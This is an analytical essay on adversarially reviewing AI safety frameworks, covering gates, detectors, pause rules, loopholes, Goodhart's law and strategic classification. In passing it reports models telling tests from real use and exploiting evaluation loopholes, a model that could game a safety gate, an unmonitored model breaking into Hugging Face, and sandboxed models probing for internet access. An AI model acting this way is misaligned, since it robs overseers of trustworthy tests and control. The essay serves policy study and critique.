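# Adversarial review of AI governance rules: testing gates, detectors and pause rules

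## Gates, detectors and pause rules

In an adversarial review of an AI governance framework, reviewers try to show that the framework's rules fail. They look for ways to pass a safety test without being safe, innocent people whom a screening system would flag, and pauses that would do more harm than the work they stopped.

Most of these rules appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish to set out which capabilities of their most advanced models trigger which safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Most such efforts remain voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them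 into law.

A gate is a condition that a developer must meet before a step such as training or release may go ahead. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says that if a model reaches the level of ability the company labels High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. OpenAI's gates have since become more frequent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI,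 2026), a post from November, describes one safety review before a model leaves sandboxed research for use by employees and another before it reaches the public.

A detector is a test that sorts people, accounts, texts or systems into flagged and not flagged. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which prepared the public for a model with strong hacking abilities, describes several. Classifiers (programs trained to sort their input into categories) check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop suspect tasks. Other monitors look for users who want help with attacks, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. Many gates include a detector, because someone has to test whether a model is dangerous before the gate's condition can take effect.

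A pause rule sets out when a process must stop and what the developer must show before restarting it. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must "halt further development" of models at the top level, Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a partial stop of this kind in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. A newer kind of pause rule sets a fixed waiting period. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait between the end of a frontier model's training and its first use in research on later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

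### If-then commitments and capability thresholds

Most of the gates and pause rules in these frameworks are if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes these as commitments that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs time to put them in place.

The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them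 can strip out its refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is that they can win political support from people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it late can sign because they expect to pay for little beyond testing. The commitments are also one response to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. An if-then commitment postpones expensive measures and fixes in advance what will trigger them.

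A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers further safeguards under a framework. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

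A model that crosses such a threshold can still be released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, distinguishes a model's dangerous capabilities from the risk that remains after safeguards are applied in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers set a threshold for each, and a very capable model that crosses the first can be released if the remaining risk is within the second.

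No test directly measures any of these thresholds. The experiment that would settle the weapons case would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model, but nobody can run it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes tests that people can run. Volunteers can do laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, or a human expert can stand in for the model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. The cheapest option is to ask the model chemistry and biology questions, and most tests in 2024 were of this simple kind. These questions are easier than the real task, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret. To address this, the primer proposes a buffer, a trigger that goes off when the dangerous ability is near but not yet clearly present.

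OpenAI handles the same gap with "indicative thresholds". These are scores, fixed in advance, at which an automated test suggests that a model may have reached the real threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then decides from all the evidence whether it has, or orders a deeper study. The "if" in a rule can therefore be a fixed score or a judgement. Anyone can check a fixed score, but it is easier to game than a judgement. The reliability of a judgement depends on the people who make it and the pressure they are under.

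METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Those counts predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version committed the company to pause if it could not put the required mitigations in place before reaching the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

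### The sample framework

Real frameworks are long and change often, which makes them awkward to argue about. A small invented one is easier to attack. The sample framework has three rules:

- The gate allows release if a model solves fewer than 20 of 100 hazardous test tasks.
- The detector scans 1,000,000 accounts for people seeking help with weapons, and the company closes the accounts it flags.
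- The pause rule stops training when a model fails the gate, until safeguards have received approval.

A score of 19 passes and a score of 20 fails. No committee weighs other evidence, which makes this gate much cruder than OpenAI's. Among real policies, it most resembles those of xAI and Magic, two developers that METR singles out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The detector is harsher than the monitors around Astra. When one of those monitors pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may only have to review the action before continuing.

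### Four outcomes and who pays for them

Each of these rules either stops something or lets it through, and each time the rule may be right or wrong. A right stop catches the feared thing, say a model that really could help a poisoner. A wrong stop, or false positive, is a flag or stop raised where the feared thing is absent. A right pass lets something harmless through. A wrong pass, or false negative, is a missed case: the feared thing is present, and no flag or stop follows. (The vocabulary is confusing at a gate, because a model that "passes" has tested negative for danger.)

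The costs fall on different people.

| Outcome | Who pays at the gate | Who pays under the detector | Who pays under the pause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stop | The developer, in lost sales, and honest users who go without the model | The person who sought the weapon | The developer, in lost time |
| Wrong stop (false positive) | The developer, and everyone the model would have helped | The innocent account holder | The developer, its users, and anyone harmed if less careful rivals take the lead |
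| Right pass | The developer, for the testing | All account holders, whose use the company scans | The developer, for the testing |
| Wrong pass (false negative) | The public | The victims of the person who went unflagged | The public |

Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which the company bears even when no one misbehaves and no legitimate work is stopped. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Customers who use the model through the API cannot review a paused action, and the task ends. OpenAI does not say how often this happens.

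The table also shows which kind of error each rule is more likely to make. At the gate, wrong stops hurt the developer and most wrong passes hurt strangers, so a developer that follows its own interest will prefer a gate that is easy to pass. The detector creates the opposite incentive. The company loses a subscription if it closes one innocent account, but it could lose its reputation if a poisoner turns out to have been a customer. A conscientious company may resist these incentives, but they suggest that a reviewer should look for wrong passes at the gate and wrong stops in the detector.

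Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the developer in the sample framework lowers the limit from 20 tasks to 10, fewer dangerous models will be released, but more harmless ones will be held back. A better test can reduce both kinds of error. The expected number of each also depends on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases where the problem being tested for is present.

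Some errors are also harder to see than others. If a rule wrongly lets something through, the resulting harm may reveal the error. But when a gate wrongly blocks a model, there is almost no evidence of the mistake, because nobody learns what the model would have done if released. A person who unjustly loses an account knows at once, but the company finds out only if that person complains and somebody listens. Counting disasters and complaints therefore gives a skewed picture of how well a rule works.

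### What the reviewer asks

Suppose the developer in the sample framework tests a model, gets a score of 15 and releases it. Several kinds of examiner might then get involved, each with a different job.

A compliance auditor asks whether the developer followed the rule. Did it run the test before release, on the same model it released, and was the score below 20? This is becoming a legal question in California, where Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish. The audit ends once the records are found to be in order, so a developer can pass even if the rule is useless.

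The Carnegie Endowment primer describes red-teaming as a dedicated team trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model and certifying the safeguards only if the attempt fails. Developers also use this method to test their own containment. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems. If a red team gets weapon-making advice out of the model that scored 15, it has shown that this model should not have passed, but it has not yet shown how a dangerous model scored 15 or whether the next one will too.

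Other researchers grade the written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This is a good way to find out what a company has committed to, but it doesn't involve trying to get around those commitments.

An adversarial reviewer tests the rule itself and can ask what could still go wrong even if the developer followed it to the letter. The evidence includes audit records, red-team results and the safety case, which is the developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

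A gate is gamed when a developer or model gets the result the rule rewards without the property the rule was meant to ensure. The developer in the sample framework might train its model to do badly on the 100 tasks while leaving the model's dangerous knowledge intact. The model might also game the gate itself. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

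To judge whom the detector harms, the reviewer needs to know how many of the million account holders the company would wrongly cut off, who they are (toxicologists, perhaps, or crime novelists), what they lose, and whether anyone will hear their appeal. An accuracy figure does not provide this information.

Anthropic argues that a pause could do more harm than carrying on. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it acknowledges in its policy that the situation had not yet arisen. The argument may still be right. To test it, a reviewer would have to find out who would overtake a paused developer, by how much, and what the pause would have achieved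 in the meantime.

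## Reading the rule for loopholes

A loophole is an action that a rule's text permits but that defeats the rule's purpose. Outside reviewers often start by looking for loopholes because this requires only the published document, not access to the developer's models, staff or records.

A reviewer asks of each clause who decides whether its condition is met, by what measure, by when, with what exceptions, and what happens if someone breaks it. For example, the main gate in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a model at the High level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision. The framework doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently". The deadline is reasonably clear, since the safeguards must be in place before deployment. There is an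 exception for cases where a competitor has released something equally dangerous. Employees can report a breach, and OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" but doesn't name a penalty.

A reviewer also has to read the clauses together, because one clause can close a loophole that another seems to leave open. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt development until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken alone, that clause would let work resume once the safeguards were written down, even if no one had built them. But another section requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

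The clause on scope is a better candidate for a loophole. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, new versions made by further training ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. Read literally, the clause could let a long series of small updates carry a model over the threshold without a new review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases, so the loophole remains only if nobody considers the combined effect of the updates.

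### An affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, read the same document more systematically. They borrowed the idea of an affordance from psychology and design, where it means an action that an object makes possible, easier or harder for a particular person. Their version grades the strength of the effect, from allowing an action, through encouraging, discouraging or requesting one, to demanding or refusing one in a way the user cannot work around. For example, a car can request that the driver buckle up by sounding a chime, or demand it by not starting until the belt is on.

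The team applied this scale to sentences in the framework and asked what each meant for OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories.

OpenAI commits to regular testing for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. By the team's count, these relate to three of the 24 categories, and the other 21 have lower priority. For three of those 21, including the risk that an AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, the framework calls for some research. For the remaining 18, it neither calls for evaluation nor prohibits it.

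This count is less serious than it sounds because OpenAI wrote the framework for a narrower purpose. The 18 include environmental harm, declining job quality and the welfare of AI systems. The framework tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucination, bias and several other problems outside the framework.

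A stronger criticism is that the three chosen categories have gaps. OpenAI does not commit to testing whether a model could help someone build lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, and it promises only research on nuclear and radiological weapons. The requirement that a harm be measurable is also suspect, because a harm can be severe even if nobody knows how to test for it.

The paper also finds that the framework "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. The evidence for this is weak. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the labels Low and Medium because they had no operational role, and the team treats the removal as encouragement. They add that OpenAI had released its o1 model after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks and for persuasion. But a rule that attaches no condition to Medium models only allows their release, and "allows"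 is weaker than "encourages" on the paper's own scale.

The finding about leadership is better supported. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject the group's recommendations, and can make decisions without the group taking part. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". This is the only refusal in the team's tables, and it applies to the safety advisers. The board may reverse a decision, but the framework does not specify when it must.

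### From "not demanded" to "not guaranteed"

Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requests safety measures but demands none, and therefore guarantees none. However, two of its provisions look like demands. Models at the High level "must have" safeguards before deployment, and the instruction for Critical models is to "halt further development".

The authors give two reasons for thinking otherwise. The first is that the framework is materially nothing more than a PDF file. But a criminal statute is also only text, and if that turned every "must" into a request, the scale could no longer separate a strict rule from a lax one. A written rule gets its force from whoever enforces it, such as a board, a regulator or a court. The authors acknowledge that they did not systematically analyse regulation. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can now be fined up to $1 million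 each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

The other ground, the leadership's power to decide how good the safeguards must be, is much better. OpenAI's leadership would breach the framework if it released a High model with no safeguards, but not if it released the model with weak safeguards and declared them sufficient over its advisers' objections, because it makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, reaches a similar conclusion more directly. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

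The conclusion that nothing is guaranteed is correct as a claim about what the text rules out, because no clause stops the leadership from waiving protection at any level. It is not a forecast of what OpenAI will do, since companies do many things that no rule compels, as OpenAI did with its early, partial stop on Astra.

All this matters more because OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in September 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, but on 1 September it used the existing framework to place Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework for its newer training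 practices as still in preparation.

Under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for reviewing the reports on each deployment in scope. In a November blog post, which is not itself a rule, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. If the new framework also says "may", a standard step will become optional, so the wording is worth checking when the framework appears.

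### How the published frameworks compare

METR counts nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six have both, namely Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. Naver and NVIDIA have a halting condition but no capability threshold, so a reader has to ask what would trigger the halt.

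Counting clauses gives a vague promise the same weight as a firm one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* tries to avoid this by scoring the wording, and it gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of its 780 judgements (one per company and criterion). Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

These percentages measure how much of an ideal framework a company has put in writing, not how safe the company is, and the assessors accept that a young industry might score low. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That number is more useful because it is hard to call a commitment impractical once a competitor has made it, although the competitor may not have had to keep it yet.

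Many of the low marks concern questions that someone looking for loopholes would ask. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including a pause, and it is often unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Even fairly specific thresholds can be hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' policies on cybersecurity. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic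 has no cybersecurity threshold. An earlier version of its policy left the level undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, which companies could exceed, and a shared way to measure it. For misuse of AI, their unit is expected harm. For each route of attack,

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. They calculate this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences over all routes. They then multiply by a factor for access, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the weights.

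Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $60 million. The model therefore adds $40 million a year, or $20 million with a factor of 0.5 for restricted access.

Outsiders could compare such figures across companies, and a regulator with the right powers could enforce a limit. But the authors chose the values in the cyber model only as illustrations, and they found too little evidence to set any minimum for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they measure the pace of progress instead. The method also leaves plenty of room for judgement, because the discretion used to interpret a word like "severe" is now used to choose the inputs. For example, choosing 0.5 rather than 0.9 for the access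 factor may decide the outcome.

### Exceptions for competitors' conduct

OpenAI's exception lets it lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, with evidence to support this.

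A serious argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get the dangerous help elsewhere, refusing to give it protects hardly anybody, while honest users lose a useful tool. Developers do depend on one another here. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's view that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations do something similar. Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave up its unilateral commitment to pause, calls safety "a collective action problem".

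The least careful developer can end up setting the level of safeguards for everyone. Suppose ten companies have OpenAI's exception and an eleventh releases a High model with almost no safeguards. Each of the ten could then lower its safeguards to just above the eleventh's. Each could also claim, perhaps truthfully, that doing so adds little risk because the others have already lowered theirs. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company applies it to its own decision. The assessors who scored the twelve frameworks found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

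OpenAI's framework may also have a loophole. When the Safety Advisory Group ordinarily judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models. Read literally, this passage would let a competitor's conduct lower the standard without requiring OpenAI to invoke the exception or acknowledge the change publicly. A charitable reader would reply that the exception governs because it is more specific, and OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a sentence.

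### Thresholds that the owner can redefine

A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can also change it. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and its leadership decides on changes as it does on other matters, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The April 2025 revision moved persuasion out of the framework and reduced nuclear and radiological weapons to a research topic. OpenAI gave reasons for both changes, including that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These reasons may be good, but OpenAI didn't need anyone outside the company to accept them.

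*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains how an owner might abuse this power. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe by figures such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without rigorously justifying them. If no one has justified a number, a developer can argue for a higher one to place its model in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh also criticises Anthropic for leaving its upper safety levels open-ended, because a company can keep postponing safeguards for dangers it has not yet defined.

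OpenAI similarly put off some of its work. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level.

The argument for discretion is that the science is unsettled. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, says qualitative thresholds give it "important flexibility" while understanding of risk assessment is still evolving. OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because people keep finding ways to improve models' performance after release. A test score is also only a proxy for danger, and a company bound by a bad proxy might have to release a model it has good reason to fear.

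That is a good reason to let a company tighten its rules quickly, but a weaker reason to let it loosen them alone. A framework could allow tightening at any time but require notice, published reasons and an outsider's consent for loosening. At a minimum, the company should publish a list of changes with its reasons, since outsiders otherwise cannot easily tell whether it is adapting its rules or retreating from them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a change log with twelve entries.

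### Loopholes in the sample framework

Tax lawyers routinely read rules this way, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues have worked on using language models to find loopholes in tax law. A reviewer could try something similar with a governance framework by giving a model the text and its stated purpose and asking for actions that comply with the text but defeat the purpose. A person would then have to check each suggestion against the framework's other clauses, because some might be false loopholes like the one about "specified" safeguards.

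The sample framework is short enough to read by hand. It includes a limit of 20 tasks, a scan of a million accounts and a stop after a failed gate.

| Question | Gate | Detector | Pause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Unclear who picks and runs the tasks | The company | Unclear who approves the safeguards |
| On what measure? | Fewer than 20 tasks solved | Unclear what counts as seeking help with weapons | The gate's score to stop, nothing definite to restart |
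| By when? | Before release | No time limit | No time limit |
| With what exceptions? | None | None, even for toxicologists | None |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The gate applies to one model at a time. A developer could release two models that each solve 19 tasks, and if the tasks were all different, a user with both could solve 38. Kasirzadeh raised this problem for real frameworks, where several models may each be below a threshold but exceed it together. The gate also doesn't specify which version of the model the developer must test. A model trained to refuse hazardous questions might score close to zero, even though a determined user could get round the refusals. OpenAI's framework deals with this by testing a version that almost never refuses.

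Under the pause rule, the head of sales could approve the safeguards. The rule requires approval of the safeguards but not their installation, and it is unclear whether the developer may start training a second model while the first one waits. The detector rule was meant to stop people who want weapons, but it also lets the company close the account of a user such as a toxicologist because of a flag alone, without a human check or an appeal.

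A drafter could close most of these loopholes, but doing so tends to bring back the discretion that a fixed rule is meant to remove. The gate could cover "any combination of the developer's models", for example, and require a new test after "any substantial change". Somebody would then have to decide which combinations to test and which changes are substantial, making the gate less simple and harder to check.

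### Text and practice

However well a framework is drafted, a company may do more than it requires, as OpenAI did when it tested o3 for bias, or less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists AI monitors that supervise a model's actions among its examples of possible safeguards. No such monitor was running on the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A reviewer could not have learned from the framework that the model was unmonitored, and would have needed records of which safeguards OpenAI had switched on for which model.

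## Models of how people game a threshold

A developer can follow a rule exactly and still produce a passing score that no longer measures what the rule-maker intended. This is a case of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about AI agents, traces the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For example, children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school admitted children based on the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

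### Four ways a measure can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a score is partly luck, so anyone who picks the best scores also tends to pick lucky ones. Suppose a developer in the sample framework trains many versions of a model and releases one that scores below 20 on the 100 hazardous tasks. The versions' true scores, meaning the averages they would get over many similar tests, are normally distributed around 25 with a standard deviation of 4, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate of a version's true score is then only 16/(16 + 9), or 64%, as far from the average as its measured score. A version that scores 19 is 6 points better than average, but its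 true score is probably about 21, so it passes when it should probably fail, even though nobody has cheated.

A reviewer who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat. The correction is harder if some errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If ξ is normally distributed, the damage is slight. But if ξ has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than G's, among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. Something similar could happen at a gate if the testing software sometimes crashed and recorded a zero, because the lowest scores would then mostly come from crashes.

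Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a measure outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Among ordinary models, those that solve fewer hazardous tasks may well be less dangerous. But a developer could drive a model's score on those tasks to zero by removing all biology from the training data. The resulting model might know too little to recognise a dangerous request, and might help with it.

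In causal Goodhart, changing the measure doesn't change the goal, often because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies optimising a model's answers against an automated judge, gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the judge may learn to favour length, and the model may then produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, careful developers might write long safety reports and also build safer models. Requiring a 200-page report to pass a gate would then mostly make reports longer rather than models safer.

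Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who is trying to beat the measure, such as a developer who trains a model to fail the 100 tasks. A model could also try to beat the measure by itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility to future work because the models in its experiments were too weak to do it, but the findings of Bengio and colleagues suggest that newer models are capable enough.

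The remedy depends on the kind of gaming. Running the test ten more times would expose a lucky score, but not a model that its developer had trained to fail, because that model would fail each time.

### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model the adversarial variant as a game between Jury, who makes the rule, and Contestant, who wants to pass.

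Contestant starts with some features x, such as the number of books at home, and a true label h(x), which is 1 if Contestant should pass and −1 if not. Jury first publishes a rule f. Contestant reads the rule and may change the features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), which both players know. Jury then applies the rule to y. Contestant's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), and Jury's payoff is the share of cases in which the result matches the true label of the original features.

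A contestant gains 2 by moving from a fail (−1) to a pass (1). One who would fail therefore makes the lowest-cost change that leads to a pass, provided it costs less than 2. One who would pass anyway changes nothing. Jury can predict these responses, so it can choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other reacts.

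How easily Jury can find that rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues obtained their main result for "separable" costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where c₁ and c₂ put a value on the starting point and the destination. The books fit this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever the extra 50 cost. For separable costs, the paper gives an efficient method that gets as close as Jury likes to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, it proves that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist.

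The model assumes that Jury publishes the rule. Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them by seeing who passes. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers can change their messages, but they lose more from some changes than from others. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers' estimate of what spammers lose by making changes was well off.

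Later researchers have mostly tried to make the costs and motives more realistic. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) allows contestants to want different results. It also objects that separable costs make moving between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. A student with good marks in maths and bad marks in French can't swap them for the reverse at no cost, and neither can a student in the opposite position. The assumption is reasonable for the number of books someone owns, since anyone can throw books away.

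*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) allows for a wider range of assumptions about how hard it is to game a classifier. In its version of the spam experiment, a classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody gamed it, but only about 54% when people did. Guessing would have scored 50%. On further datasets, a classifier that anticipated gaming came close to the accuracy possible without gaming.

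### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the gate in the sample framework, which a model passes by scoring below 20. Suppose passing is worth 10 units to the developer, and each point the developer takes off the score without reducing the danger lowers its payoff by 2 units. Suppose also that the score is an average over many runs, so it needn't be a whole number.

A developer can then fake up to 10/2 = 5 points before the cost exceeds the benefit. Developers with honest scores from 20 up to 25 gain by gaming, and those at 25 break even. The rule-maker can respond by moving the line to 15. A developer at 22 would then have to fake seven points, which costs more than passing is worth, so it doesn't try. Only developers with honest scores below 20 pass, as the rule-maker originally wanted, but those from 15 up to 20 now have to fake points to do so.

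| Honest score | Line at 20 | Line at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |
| 17 | Passes at no cost | Passes after paying just over 4 |
| 22 | Passes after paying just over 4 | Fails, as passing would cost over 14 |
| 27 | Fails, as passing would cost over 14 | Fails, as passing would cost over 24 |

The developer at 17 did nothing wrong but has to spend 4 units on looking safer than it needs to be. Milli and colleagues study this kind of burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). If honest scores are evenly spread between 15 and 20, each developer in that range spends 5 units on average without making its models any safer. A developer at 17 that refuses to fake anything fails, so the stricter line also penalises honesty. However, in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, a mild adjustment to the classifier reduced such burdens with little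 or no loss of accuracy.

Making scores more expensive to fake would be better than moving the line. If each faked point cost 10 units, only developers within one point of the line would gain by gaming, and the rule-maker could leave the line almost where it was.

The developer at 17 could also make its model genuinely safer. Hardt and colleagues' game doesn't allow for this, because Jury's accuracy depends on the features people had at the start. In AI governance, much of the point of a gate is to make models genuinely safer. Whether a gate does so depends partly on whether removing a point of real danger is harder than hiding it.

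For the line at 15 to work as intended, the rule-maker must also know what passing is worth and what faking costs. If faking a point actually costs 1 unit, developers can gain by faking up to ten points, and the line lets through everyone with an honest score below 25. The example further assumes that all developers have the same costs, calculate correctly and have no scruples. It predicts unusually many scores just under the line and few just over it, but it can't predict which tricks people will discover, and a new trick can suddenly change the cost of faking.

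### Training compute as a threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. A large training run is also difficult to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

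Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do. A developer can greatly improve a finished model with a comparatively small amount of further training, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. A rule can also count this later training, but somebody has to keep a running total and decide when it has changed enough to matter.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, is harder to deal with. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and the small one took 10^24. The small model is at a tenth of the European threshold, but it may have much of the large model's ability. The rule could also count the large model's compute, but it would then need a way to treat a company that distilled a competitor's model and doesn't know how much compute that model took.

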